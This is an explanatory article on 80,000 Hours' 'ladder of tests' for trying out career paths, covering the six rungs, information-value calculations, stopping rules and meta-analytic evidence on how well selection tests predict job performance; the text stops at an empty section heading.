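# The "ladder of tests": 80,000 Hours' method for exploring career paths

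## What is the ladder of tests, and how is it used?

The ladder of tests is a method for trying out a career in steps, or rungs, from the smallest commitment to the largest, and deciding after each whether to continue. Someone considering economics, for example, first reads about it for an afternoon, then talks to an economist, then tries a project of a few weeks, and takes a job or starts a degree only if economics still looks good. The early rungs, called "cheap tests", teach something about a career in hours or weeks.

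The advice comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that Benjamin Todd and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded in Oxford in 2011 to help people find work that does good. The name refers to the hours in a typical career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. In 80,000 Hours' *Why read this guide?*, Todd reports over 50 staff, more than 10 million readers and more than 3,000 people who say they changed career path because of the advice, which now focuses mostly on AI. He also calculates that if planning could make a career's hours 1% better used, planning would be worth up to 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work.

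### Personal fit and the four stages

The ladder mainly estimates personal fit. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines this as how well a person can expect to perform in a job, compared with the typical person in the field, if they work at it. The organisation treats fit as a multiplier, so a person's expected impact is the average impact of people in the job times their fit. Someone twice as good as average in a job with half the average impact would therefore have the same expected impact as an average performer in the higher-impact job.

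80,000 Hours gives fit so much weight because performance is so unequal. It cites a study of leaders in several fields, in which the top tenth of performers made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. Doing well also brings reputation and connections that help in other work, and a sense of competence that makes a job more satisfying. The organisation concedes that some of the inequality is due to luck. For example, two equally skilled researchers can choose equally promising questions, and one question turns out to be far easier. The spread in performance therefore overstates how much anyone could gain from a better-fitting job.

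If people could sense their fit by introspection, they would need no tests. 80,000 Hours thinks they mostly cannot, since even employers' best selection methods predict performance only weakly. It recommends working like a scientist, in four stages:

1. Rank the options by best guess, however uncertain the ranking feels.
2. List the key uncertainties, meaning the open questions whose answers would most change the ranking.
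3. Investigate those questions with cheap tests, arranged as a ladder.
4. Update the ranking, and go round again if necessary.

The third stage is useful only if you identify the important questions in the second. 80,000 Hours finds that these are usually mundane, such as "If I applied to this job, would I get it?" or whether the pay would cover a student loan. Another is what the work is like hour by hour. People picture a professor lecturing in a tweed jacket and overlook the grant applications and administration.

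### The six rungs

80,000 Hours gives the example of a reader who wants to try out economics and makes the mistake of applying straight for a master's degree. It suggests reading a textbook or taking a single course instead. To extend the example, suppose this reader ranks economic research first and data analysis in a company second, but does not know whether the daily work would suit them, whether research jobs require a master's, or whether a good programme would admit them.

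The first rung takes two to five hours and involves reading 80,000 Hours' career reviews (profiles of particular jobs) and its research on the relevant topic, and asking AI chatbots what the jobs are like. The economics reader can find out which jobs require a further degree and what economists do all day, but will learn much less about their own abilities. A chatbot can tailor its answers, but it can also mislead. 80,000 Hours offers its own AI adviser, which users rated 6.0 out of 7 on average across 911 responses. The rating form appears after the adviser's fourth message, too early for anyone to know whether the advice was sound. The announcement, *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*, warns of poorly calibrated answers and recommends discussing the adviser's conclusions with a friend or mentor.

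The next step is to spend two hours talking to one person in the field. *How to investigate your career uncertainties and make a judgement call* describes talking to people as often the most useful step, because the right person has fresher and more personal information than anything in print. An economist could tell the reader in ten minutes whether the master's is necessary. 80,000 Hours warns that the other person is probably interviewing the reader informally. The conversation also gives only one opinion, from someone who chose to stay in economics.

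The third rung is to spend another two hours talking with a friend. The friend may know nothing about economics and can say little about the job itself, but they know the reader and might point out that the reader has dropped every statistics course they started. An outsider can also catch an assumption that the reader thought too obvious to check.

The next step is to spend twenty hours talking to three more people in the field and reading one or two books. The reader can compare these accounts to learn what separates the economists who do well from the rest, and how they themselves measure up. 80,000 Hours particularly recommends talking to people who have done some hiring. It also advises averaging at least five expert opinions about one's chances, but the ladder includes only four conversations, so a reader who wants that forecast would need to arrange one more. Everything the reader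 has learned by this point is secondhand, unless one of the books is a textbook with exercises, which would give them a first taste of the work.

The fifth rung is a project of one to four weeks, and it is the first in which the reader produces something. They might take a short course with marked problem sets, or try to reproduce a published result from public data. 80,000 Hours suggests watching the rate of improvement more than the level, since a beginner's level mostly reflects inexperience. The 2017 edition of Todd's *80,000 Hours*, the organisation's older book, describes a similar real case. A student called Dillon, who could not imagine studying anything except philosophy, took economics and computer science as minor courses, liked them more than expected, and began planning a doctorate in economics.

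80,000 Hours also counts a round of job applications as a project, reasoning that employers have watched many people succeed and fail in the role and so are usually best placed to predict who will do well. An offer is therefore fairly good evidence of fit, but a rejection is harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours' *high impact roles hire differently* describes employers with unusual standards and long series of work tests, whose quirks have thrown off promising applicants. A rejection from such an employer can be a false negative, wrongly marking a good option as a bad one.

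80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* similarly recommends applying to graduate school as a relatively quick way for a would-be biotech researcher to learn how realistic a PhD is. This is compatible with the complaint about economics enthusiasts who apply for a master's, because applying takes only days and answers one of the reader's three questions, while enrolling is the large investment.

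The master's degree itself comes only on the sixth rung, a commitment of 2 to 24 months, alongside internships and work placements. 80,000 Hours likes trial positions of a couple of months, because both sides then want to assess the fit quickly. This rung shows what sustained work is like, which four weeks cannot. But it still tests a person in only one setting, and they may perform differently in another. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in the industry rankings after another firm poached them. A master's also tests studying economics, and a few months as a research assistant would be closer to the job.

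People sometimes climb this high on the ladder when they don't need to. Todd's older book presents a graduate named Jess as a model explorer. Jess expected to dislike finance, spent several months working in it, disliked it, and ruled it out. Talking to a few people in finance might have settled the question with a day's effort, though Jess would have been less sure of the answer.

The six rungs are a template, and the specific tests depend on the field. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *how to make career decisions and have impact* points out that a test of fit for biology looks very different from one for journalism, and that people easily believe they have understood the general advice while missing details that matter.

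The first four rungs take 26 to 29 hours, less than 0.04% of an 80,000-hour career. A four-week project adds 160 hours, or 0.2%. Two years of full-time work or study take about 4,000 hours, or 5%, which is five times the planning time in Todd's calculation. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the early rungs, since a job also pays a salary and a degree provides a qualification. These figures are for a single option. In his older book, Todd asks readers to keep a shortlist of three to five, and taking all of them through the first four rungs would take 78 to 145 hours.

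### When to stop, and when to look again

80,000 Hours recommends ending the research when the best guess stops changing or the time set aside for the decision runs out, whether or not the person feels confident. Some questions cannot be answered in the time available, and the organisation suspects that readers who reach its planning articles already tend to over-analyse. A footnote gives the technical version of the rule, which is to stop once the expected value of further information is less than the cost of the tests.

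The first condition, that the guess holds steady, is informative only if the tests could have changed the guess. Five conversations with contented economists will probably leave economics on top whether or not it is the best option. 80,000 Hours partly addresses this by telling readers to consider what would eliminate their top option or lift another one above it. The reader considering economics might look for someone who left the field.

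How much time to set aside depends on how hard the choice is to undo. Medical school is roughly a seven-year commitment, so months of investigation can be worth it. A new job deserves much less if the person can return to their old one, because trying it takes little more effort than researching it. The master's falls in between. Todd's older book applies the same idea to the order in which people try things. Moving from business to a nonprofit is easier than the reverse, so someone torn between them should take the business job first.

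Testing continues after a person starts a job. *Career planning series* describes much of a career as a series of experiments, each lasting 6 to 24 months and ending in a review. People who are uncertain and learning fast should choose shorter intervals. A review can also be tied to an event. For example, an academic might decide to reconsider if they haven't published a certain number of papers by a certain date. The main question at a review is what the person has learned since the last plan, and whether it calls for a change. Setting the date in advance helps people avoid both second-guessing the plan every week and going years without reviewing it.

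### How the wording changed from 2016 to 2026

The ladder has kept the same basic structure for a decade. The 2016 version appears in the organisation's self-published book, Todd's *80,000 Hours* (2016), which was later re-typeset with only 15 minor edits. Todd used policy advising as the example there, with volunteering on a political campaign as a possible project.

The second version is part of an online planning series. *A new, cause-general career planning process* introduced the series and had reader comments by early December 2020. *A (free) weekly career planning course for positive impact* (80000_Hours, 2021) offered the series as a weekly course on 1 July 2021. This version of the ladder adds job applications to the project rung. It is meant for any career, but it still suggests a blog on "the policy area you want to focus on", which is left over from the earlier version.

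Hilton and 80000_Hours (2023), in *Announcing the new 80,000 Hours Career Guide, by Benjamin Todd*, explain that the organisation set the guide aside in 2019 in favour of a more serious series. The time readers spent fell more than it expected, and it relaunched the guide on 4 September 2023 with improved advice on personal fit and exploration. Todd then spent most of a year revising the guide for a commercial edition, according to Bella and 80000_Hours (2026), in *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May*. Penguin published the book on 26 May 2026 in the United States and two days later in Britain. A review on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *80,000 Hours* (2026), quotes the book's ladder in full, and the six rungs and their times match those in the current online guide.

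| Rung | 2016 book | Planning series | Current guide and 2026 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Career reviews, web searches (1–2 hours) | Career reviews, web searches (1–2 hours) | Career reviews, topic research, AI chatbots (2–5 hours) |
| One person in the field | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| A friend's outside view | None | None | 2 hours |
| Three more people, one or two books | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
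| Project of 1–4 weeks | Campaign volunteering, policy blog | Job applications, volunteering, policy blog | Job applications, volunteering, side project |
| Commitment | 2–24 months | 2–24 months | 2–24 months |

Asking a friend is less new than the table makes it look, since the planning series has readers send their plan to a couple of friends or advisers before they start on the ladder. A more important change is that the current guide only asks readers to "re-evaluate" after each step, while Todd's 2016 version told them to ask whether policy advising was still among their most promising options, and to go on only if it was. The older instruction is more useful to the economics enthusiast because it makes clear that a discouraging twenty hours is a reason to drop the master's and start on the second option in the ranking.

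## Why should cheap tests come first, and where does the idea come from?

Todd's 2016 rule is to go on to the next test only while an option still looks promising. This saves a lot of time when a discouraging result is right, but it can also lead someone to give up the best career open to them because of a misleading result. Weighing the time saved against that risk requires some way to estimate the value of a test.

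### What a test is worth

The information value of a test is how much it raises the expected value of the best choice a person can make. A test that cannot change the choice has no information value. In *Career exploration*, a 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd counts information value as part of what a job is worth, alongside its immediate impact and the skills, contacts and reputation it brings. A job that someone hated and left can therefore have been worth taking if it saved them years in the wrong field.

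It follows from this definition that people should stop testing once the expected information value is less than the cost of the tests, which is 80,000 Hours' formal stopping rule. Some options are much more worth testing than others. 80,000 Hours looks for options that might be much better than the person's current best guess, that the person is unsure about, and that they can learn about fairly quickly. Many of the people it advises are tempted to try accounting or consulting. These jobs can teach useful skills, but trying them often has little information value because most of these people are already fairly certain that corporate work is not their best long-term path. Similarly, Jess expected to dislike finance and did.

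Quick, inexpensive tests come first because they can make longer, more expensive ones unnecessary. If a week of reading and conversations rules out a career, it can save someone two years on a degree. But this only helps if the conclusions reached in that week are right often enough.

### What a false negative costs

In an invented example, someone's current path is worth 100 points over a whole career. An alternative has a 10% chance of being worth 300 points and is otherwise worth 50. A two-year trial would show which, but the person would lose 5 points by doing it, since two years are 5% of a 40-year career. They would lose 0.05 points by spending forty hours on reading and conversations.

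The alternative is worth only 75 on average, so without a test the person should stay where they are. With the trial, they switch in the 10% of cases where the alternative turns out to be good and return to the old path in the rest. This averages 120, so the trial has an information value of 20. After subtracting the trial's cost, the average is 115.

Now suppose the person spends the forty hours first, as a screen, and does the trial only if the alternative still looks good. The screen lets through 40% of bad options and either 90% or 80% of good ones.

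| Strategy | Chance of doing the trial | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the current path | 0% | 100 |
| Go straight to the trial | 100% | 115 |
| Screen first, letting through 90% of good options | 45% | 115.7 |
| Screen first, letting through 80% of good options | 44% | 113.75 |

With the better screen, the person skips the trial 55% of the time, which saves 2.75 points. The screen also wrongly rejects one in ten good options, which loses 2 points on average. Subtracting another 0.05 for the screen itself leaves a net gain of 0.7 points. The weaker screen saves about as much, but its wrong rejections lose 4 points, so the person would do better to go straight to the trial. A screen breaks even if it lets through about 86% of good options.

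The more a good outcome is worth, the larger the share of good options the screen must let through. If a good outcome were worth 1,000 instead of 300, that share would rise to about 97%. Such a large upside is plausible if, as 80,000 Hours argues, some of the paths open to a person do 10 or 100 times as much good as others.

The weaker screen does harm only because the person follows its result. After a discouraging result, the alternative still has a 3.6% chance of being the good one. A 3.6% chance of gaining 200 points is worth about 7 points, which is more than the person gives up by doing the trial, so under the stopping rule they should do it anyway. After a discouraging result from the better screen, the chance is 1.8%, which is worth less than 4 points, so they should stop. A test low on the ladder should therefore seldom rule out an option with a large upside.

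An encouraging result can also mislead. An alternative that passes the better screen has a 20% chance of being good, so it is worth exactly 100 on average, no more than the current path. The forty hours alone give no reason to switch, and someone who applied the stopping rule only to that rung would conclude that it was not worth doing. All of its value comes from helping the person decide whether to do the trial, so the rule has to account for later rungs too.

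Given these numbers, the 2016 instruction looks too strict. If "promising" means good on average, the alternative in the example is ruled out before the first rung, with 75 points against 100. The instruction works better if readers judge options largely by how good they could be. In its current guide, 80,000 Hours similarly warns readers not to rule themselves out of great careers too early, and gives the example of Oprah Winfrey, who lost a job as a news anchor after being told she was "unfit for TV". One famous exception cannot show how often early judgements are wrong. But even employers' tests predict performance only weakly, so 86% is a lot to expect from some reading and a few conversations.

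Designing tests better can reduce these errors. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Luisa Rodriguez describes people who try out research by doing a project alone. They may struggle to stay motivated and conclude that research doesn't suit them, although in a real job they would have a manager. Alex Lawsen, who then ran the organisation's advising team, describes the opposite problem, a test that nobody can fail. An aspiring writer who posts one anonymous draft every six months can go on for two years without learning whether they write well. Lawsen suggests being able to describe, before starting, a result that would mean the option isn't working. For example, someone could spend ten hours over a weekend summarising part of a field, then ask a few people who know the field whether the summary makes sense.

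### Older versions of the idea

80,000 Hours names several sources for its thinking about exploration. It recommends Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything* for its explanation of information value, and cites David Epstein's *Range* for the argument that most people try several paths before they settle. It also interviewed Brian Christian, co-author of *Algorithms to Live By*, about how computer science can inform decisions such as when to quit a job. The 80,000 Hours format for career plans, with a preferred plan, nearby alternatives and a fallback, comes from *The Start-Up of You* by the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman.

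The rungs have older parallels in career advice. Richard Bolles's *What Color Is Your Parachute?*, first published in 1970, popularised the informational interview, in which someone asks a worker about their job without asking to be hired. 80,000 Hours also recommends these interviews and uses the same name. Todd's 2016 book mentions Bolles only as an example of the approach it rejects, in which readers list what they want from a job and hope they know themselves well enough. This is a little unfair, since Bolles also told readers to go and talk to people.

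In the 1950s, the psychologist Donald Super divided working life into stages, including an exploration stage from roughly 15 to 24, when young people try out roles through study and early jobs. 80,000 Hours has a similar scheme, in which people typically explore from 18 to 24, build skills until about 34, and then use them. Super was mainly describing how careers develop, while 80,000 Hours tells people what to prioritise at each stage. Both allow for people exploring again later in life when they change direction.

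*Designing Your Life*, by the Stanford design teachers Bill Burnett and Dave Evans, is perhaps the closest parallel to the ladder of tests. It came out in 2016, the same year as Todd's book, and applies to careers the designers' practice of building a rough prototype before the real product. Readers prototype a career first through conversations, then through short experiences such as shadowing someone at work.

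Herminia Ibarra's *Working Identity* (2003), a study of people who changed career in mid-life, also recommends small experiments. Ibarra argues that people change by trying things, and that they have no fixed true self to discover and then match to a job. Her view conflicts with the worked example above, which assumes that the alternative is worth either 300 or 50 from the start and that the tests only reveal which. If people grow into careers, a short test will tend to undervalue the ones that take longest to grow into, which is another source of false negatives. 80,000 Hours accepts part of this, since it tells readers that they mostly build their abilities instead of discovering them.

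### Which option to test first, and for how long

The economist Martin Weitzman solved a similar problem mathematically in 1979. He imagined a row of closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a known cost of opening. The searcher can open them in any order and keep the best prize found. A box's reservation value is the guaranteed prize that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. The best strategy is to open boxes in order from highest to lowest reservation value, and to stop once the best prize so far beats the reservation value of every box still closed.

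In the invented example, the trial of the alternative has a reservation value of 250, because a 10% chance of gaining another 50 points is worth exactly the 5 points given up to run the trial. Suppose another option is equally likely to be worth 100 or 120 and also takes 5 points to try. Its average value is higher, at 110 against 75, but its reservation value is only 110, so the long shot should be tried first. However, opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals everything about it at once, while each rung of a ladder reveals only a little about an option, so his result is a better guide to the order of the options than to the order of the rungs.

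A more famous puzzle, the secretary problem, concerns how long to search. An employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and cannot call anyone back. The aim is to hire the best candidate. The solution is to reject the first 37% and then take the next candidate who is better than everyone so far. If the employer rejects the first fraction *x* of a large pool, the chance of hiring the best candidate is *x* ln(1/*x*). This chance is highest when *x* is 1/*e*, or about 37%, and its value there is also about 37%.

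Over a 40-year career, the rule would mean almost 15 years of exploring. In the 2021 article, 80,000 Hours reduces this to 5–20% of a career, or two to eight years. The puzzle assumes that searching has no downside and that only the best option counts, whereas a career explorer gives up years of useful work and would be happy with the second-best of fifty options. People also know something about careers before they try them, so they need less searching. However, longer exploration is safer than the puzzle implies, because people can often return to a path they left, and because they become more productive with experience, so the early years they spend exploring are their least productive. 80,000 Hours judges that the reasons for a shorter search outweigh these, but it does not calculate the 5–20%. The current guide drops the figure, and 80,000 Hours' *When should you settle in your career?*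 says only that it is reasonable to set aside some time for trying different paths.

Both articles also give examples that seem to justify much longer searches. 80,000 Hours imagines a 50% chance of finding a career four times as good as the default, and concludes that someone with ten years left could spend up to five of them looking. Five years is close to the break-even point and should not be read as a target, because the gain comes from finding the better career early. If the person can return to the default after an unsuccessful search, the exact break-even point is six years, meaning that someone who searched for that long would on average end up no better off than someone who never looked.

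### Starting with the largest upside

80,000 Hours usually prefers that people rank careers by how good each would be in its best 10% of scenarios and try the top one first, rather than plan to try several. The person stays if it is going very well and otherwise moves to the next. Someone at the very start of a career might look at the best 5% of scenarios, and an older person at the best 20%, before eventually choosing whatever they expect to be best. With this strategy, the person might not need to try a second career.

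The approach resembles what computer scientists call upper-confidence algorithms. 80,000 Hours explains it with a slot machine on which one arm always pays $2 and another is equally likely to pay $0 every time or $3 every time. A player with one pull should choose the safe arm, because the uncertain arm pays only $1.50 on average. With two pulls, starting with either arm is equally good. With three or more, the player should start with the uncertain arm, because if it pays nothing they can switch after losing only one turn. The same reasoning explains why young people should aim higher, as they have more chances left.

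The strategy depends on a realistic estimate of the odds. In the worked example, the trial is worthwhile only if the alternative has at least a 2.5% chance of being good. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which more than 75% of top-division college basketball players expected to turn professional, when about 2% did. Someone who put the chance at 10% when it was really 2% would take a trial that wasn't worthwhile. The guide also cites research finding that people tend to underrate themselves, relative to others, at difficult tasks. People can therefore estimate too high or too low, and spending a few hours with people who hire in the field is a quick way to check. The ladder thus complements the upside strategy, because someone can choose which option to test first by its upside, then use the early rungs to check whether that upside is real.

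It also depends on people leaving when a trial goes badly, which many find hard after spending years on it. 80,000 Hours points to an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, in which 22,500 people who could not decide whether to make a major change flipped a coin. Those who made an important change reported gaining 2.2 points of happiness out of 10. 80,000 Hours thinks a replication might find a smaller effect. The participants were also already torn about a change, so the result is weak evidence about people who are content.

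Neither the ladder nor the upside strategy can test an option that nobody has thought of. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests trying one or two "wildcards" outside one's normal experience. Todd learned Chinese in China before university without a clear purpose, and years later helped run conferences on cooperation between China and the West.

### Careers that are hard to re-enter, and other costs

The calculation so far assumes that someone can leave their current path and come back. People often can't return to what 80,000 Hours calls "elevator" careers. Its main example is academia, where people who leave after a PhD rarely get back onto the track to a permanent post, although re-entry is easier in economics and computer science. Suppose the old path in the worked example is worth only 80 to someone who returns after a failed trial. Going straight to the trial then yields 97, which is worse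 than staying put. Screening first yields 108.5 with the better screen and 106.55 with the weaker one. Cheap tests are most valuable when returning is hard, because a person can read and talk to people without giving up their place.

The timing of larger tests also matters. 80,000 Hours advises people who are unsure about academia to try other work before the PhD, because they can still return to a standard path through graduate school. Someone already in an elevator career can stay until it becomes clear that they are unlikely to do exceptionally well.

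Delay is a separate drawback. A person who spends three years exploring does three years less of the work they were exploring for, and some opportunities are time-limited. 80,000 Hours mentions fast-moving technologies, which become harder to influence over time. This is a good argument against a long tour of careers, but it applies only weakly to the early rungs because they take days.

One risk of the early rungs is that people never move past them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lawsen describes people who read about a field for a couple of hours a week and are in the same position six months later. Lawsen recommends deciding in advance how much information to gather, and thinks that pure information-gathering should rarely take even 20% as long as the work it informs. For a two-year trial, 20% would be about 800 hours, so forty hours is well within the limit. People can have a similar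 problem after they start a job. Rodriguez spent six or seven years without staying in any role for more than 12 months, partly because there always seemed to be something more important to do.

Finally, testing takes money and free time, which people have in very unequal amounts. The worked example measures forty hours as a share of a career, but for someone with a full-time job and small children, forty hours might be all the spare time in two months, and an unpaid internship may be impossible. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many people cannot afford to explore. Lawsen suggests that busy people book a weekend for one concentrated attempt, which helps with time more than with money. 80,000 Hours recommends a financial fallback plan, such as living on savings, returning to an old job or sleeping on a friend's sofa while working in a café. People with dependants may find none of these acceptable,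 and the guide advises them to build a safety net before taking larger risks.

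## How well do such tests predict who will do well?

Most of the evidence on whether early tests predict later success comes from employers. Psychologists judge a selection test by its validity, the correlation (r) between people's test results and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the test is useless, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. 80,000 Hours has relied on two large summaries of this research, one from 1998 and one from 2022, which rank the tests quite differently.

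### How the evidence changed

In his 2016 book, Todd used Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of 85 years of studies. Work sample tests, which are short graded tasks that imitate the job, had the highest correlation with job performance, at 0.54. Structured interviews and IQ tests followed at 0.51, and job tryouts, in which someone does the work for a trial period, reached 0.44. Todd observed that, apart from IQ tests, the best predictors were those closest to the actual work, and concluded that people should get as close to it as they can. This is a good argument for the project and internship rungs.

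The current guide uses a 2022 reanalysis by the psychologist Paul Sackett and three colleagues. Structured interviews, where the interviewer asks set questions and rates the answers against traits the job requires, now rank highest at 0.42. Job knowledge tests follow at 0.40, then biographical data at 0.38. Work samples have fallen to 0.33.

These correlations are easier to judge as probabilities. If test scores and performance are both normally distributed with a correlation of r, someone in the top half on the test has a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of being in the top half on performance. This follows from treating performance as a mix of the test score, with weight r, and everything the test misses, with weight √(1 − r²). A plot of these two parts against each other is a cloud of points that is equally dense in every direction. The people who are above average on both the test and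 performance fill a wedge of the cloud with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), out of a full circle of 2π. Dividing their share by one half, the share of people who are above average on the test, gives the formula.

| Selection test | Validity, 1998 | Chance that a top-half scorer performs in the top half | Validity, 2022 | Same chance, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 68% | 0.33 | 61% |
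| Structured interview | 0.51 | 67% | 0.42 | 64% |
| Cognitive ability (IQ) | 0.51 | 67% | 0.31 | 60% |
| Job knowledge | 0.48 | 66% | 0.40 | 63% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 62% | 0.19 | 56% |
| Biographical data | 0.35 | 61% | 0.38 | 62% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 56% | 0.07 | 52% |
| Match with interests | 0.10 | 53% | 0.24 | 58% |

Even the best test on the 2022 list is wrong about more than a third of the people it places in the top half, compared with half for a coin toss. 80,000 Hours concludes from both summaries that nobody can predict performance with confidence. In the new figures, tests based on interests do slightly better than an unstructured interview, which weakens 80,000 Hours' view that these career quizzes are among the worst predictors.

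The odds also show how much weight a discouraging result deserves. In the earlier worked example, an alternative career had a 10% chance of being very good, and a strict screen was worth using only if it let through at least 86% of good options. If "very good" means that the person would perform in the top tenth, a screen that lets through 40% of the other options would let through about 82% of the good ones at a validity of 0.54, 73% at 0.42, and 66% at 0.33, all below the required 86%.

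A more lenient rule works better. The two-year trial in that example was worthwhile as long as the alternative had at least a 2.5% chance of being very good. With a validity of 0.33, only a score in the bottom 4% lowers the chance below 2.5%, and with a validity of 0.42, a score in the bottom 12% does. Someone with a high-upside option should therefore drop it only after a very bad result.

### The dispute over range restriction

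Employers can measure job performance only for the people they hire. If a firm hires only the applicants who score highest on a test, its employees' scores will be close together and will explain little about who performs well, even though the test may have been good at screening out weaker applicants. Psychologists call this problem range restriction, and they correct for it by estimating what the correlation between scores and performance would have been if every applicant had been hired.

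The correction requires knowing how much more the applicants' scores varied than the employees' scores. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that this information usually comes from studies that test applicants and then follow the ones who get the job. But about 80% of studies test existing employees, whom the firm usually hired on some other basis, so their scores may vary almost as much as applicants' scores. Earlier summaries applied the same large correction to both kinds of study, so Sackett and colleagues think those summaries overstated validity. Sackett and colleagues make no correction where they lack a sound basis for one.

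Critics reply that failing to correct is also an error. They cite evidence that employees' scores vary about 90% as much as applicants' on personality tests, but only about 70% as much on cognitive tests. Under the standard formula for people hired on the test itself, a correlation of 0.33 among employees would mean 0.36 among applicants for personality tests and 0.45 for cognitive tests. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran argue in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023) that many studies of existing employees do show range restriction, and that Sackett's team assumed otherwise without checking. Replying to another group of critics in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), the team endorses corrections wherever the necessary data exist, but maintains that severe restriction is uncommon in these studies.

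The two sides still disagreed in 2025. In *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) object to ranking tests when only some of the estimates have been corrected, and to comparing traits, such as cognitive ability, with methods, such as interviews, that can measure many traits. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that most of these objections are unrelated to their rule for missing data.

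The dispute matters less for the ladder than for employers. Even the larger correction would raise the odds for a work sample only from 61% to 65%. The estimate for work samples also fell for a different reason. In 2005, Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Lynn McFarland found serious problems in an old review that may have inflated the 0.54 figure. They combined the relevant studies and estimated 0.33, without correcting for range restriction.

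Validity also varies a lot around these averages. Sackett and colleagues estimate that, across the middle 80% of settings, it runs from 0.18 to 0.66 for structured interviews and from 0.21 to about 0.45 for work samples. A good work sample therefore predicts performance much better than a poor interview. The researchers also find that tests tailored to a particular job generally predict better than tests of general traits. These results support a weaker version of Todd's older conclusion, that getting close to the work is still useful but not clearly better than a well-designed set of questions.

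### Does asking insiders work like a structured interview?

80,000 Hours changed its advice as the evidence changed. It now suggests asking people in the field which traits drive success, and then asking how one compares, because structured interviews and biographical data predict well. It still recommends trying the work, but as another method and no longer as its main conclusion.

The new advice is sensible, but the validity figures give it only weak support. A structured interviewer asks many candidates comparable questions and scores the answers. A career changer's coffee with an economist is closer to an unstructured interview, which has a validity of 0.19. The economist also has less reason than an employer to be frank, because the economist loses nothing if the career changer makes a mistake.

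Biographical data has a similar problem. The figure of 0.38 is for questionnaires scored using statistical analysis of which past experiences went with good performance. When designers choose the scoring by judgement instead, Sackett and colleagues put the validity at only 0.22. An insider's list of what makes a good economist is a judgement of this kind. Insiders know their successful colleagues well, but they rarely see how people with the same traits fared after leaving the field. 80,000 Hours advises asking people who have done some hiring, which helps because they have also seen candidates who turned out badly.

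### From employers' tests to testing yourself

A project at home usually lacks the trained grader that an employer's work sample has, and people are not very good at grading themselves. Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses in 2014 and found an average correlation of 0.29 between how people rated their abilities and how they performed. If someone's grade for their own project agrees with an expert's grade only that well, and otherwise has no bearing on how they would do in the job, the project's validity would be 0.33 × 0.29, or about 0.10, which gives odds of 53%. This is probably too pessimistic, because some projects come with an objective mark and people also learn whether they enjoy the work. But it shows how much of a project's value can depend on getting someone competent to look at it.

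The choice of task matters too. Employers are supposed to design a work sample by analysing the job and copying its important parts, but people testing themselves will often choose the part that interests them most. A would-be economist who spends three weeks reading about inequality, for example, has not tested whether they can clean a dataset. Asking an insider to suggest the task would help, and would be a better use of the conversation than asking for a general opinion.

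Short tests can also be noisy. Sackett and colleagues describe a study of supermarket cashiers in which cashiers' speeds in different weeks correlated at 0.80 on average. Averaging four weeks raised the reliability to 0.95. Performance in research and writing varies much more from week to week than speed at scanning groceries, so a four-week project should be noticeably more informative than a one-week project. Even a four-week project may show what someone can do with special effort, while a career depends more on what they do in an ordinary month.

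The largest gap is probably that most people using the ladder are beginners. Sackett and colleagues warn that work samples and job knowledge tests are generally unsuitable for jobs where people learn the necessary skills after they start. A philosophy student's first attempt at econometrics mostly measures whether they have studied econometrics. For jobs with long training, the researchers consider cognitive ability the best available predictor, although nobody had yet rechecked the evidence on training for range restriction. Someone considering a long degree might therefore learn more from how easily they picked up related subjects than from the quality of their first project.

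Predictions are also less accurate over longer periods. 80,000 Hours notes that the hiring studies cover only the first couple of years in a job. It cites a 2014 meta-analysis in which the amount of deliberate practice explained about 20% of the differences in performance in fields such as sport, chess and music, and only 1% in other professions. Researchers dispute the exact figures, but 80,000 Hours thinks they agree that even the best predictors of long-term expertise are weak.

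In one respect, tests suit people choosing a career better than employers choosing between applicants. Job applicants have already chosen a field that roughly suits them, which narrows the differences between them. Someone still deciding between economics, nursing and journalism may be far better suited to one than to another. A short test could detect a difference that large even if it could not rank economists against each other.

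### Do the guide's remedies help?

Averaging five or more expert predictions helps to the extent that the experts make different mistakes. Sackett and colleagues report that different supervisors' ratings of the same manager correlate at only about 0.46. If five experts' forecasts correlated this much, the validity of their average would be about a third higher than that of a single forecast. For forecasts as good as an unstructured interview, averaging would raise validity from 0.19 to 0.25, and the odds from 56% to 58%. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that the experts share, such as favouring people with backgrounds like their own.

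The advice to watch how fast someone improves has less support. 80,000 Hours says the rate of improvement is "probably" a better predictor of long-term success than current performance, but cites no study. Improvement is also harder to measure. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate with each other at 0.6, the difference between their scores has a reliability of only 0.5. Two graded exercises would therefore be too few to give a usable trend, but several over a month would be enough.

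The case for letting employers judge is stronger, because they can combine several tests. Using the 2022 figures, Sackett and colleagues calculate that the best-weighted combination of six common predictors has a validity of 0.61, which gives odds of 71%. This also supports using different kinds of rungs, since a conversation and a project can reveal different problems. But many employers don't use the best methods, and they still make a lot of mistakes. 80,000 Hours mentions a headhunting firm that reviewed 20,000 placements and found that about 40% of senior hires had gone within 18 months, although some may have left for better jobs. Rejections also depend on the competition, since if fifty equally able people apply for one job, forty-nine will be rejected.

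### Evidence from outside hiring tests

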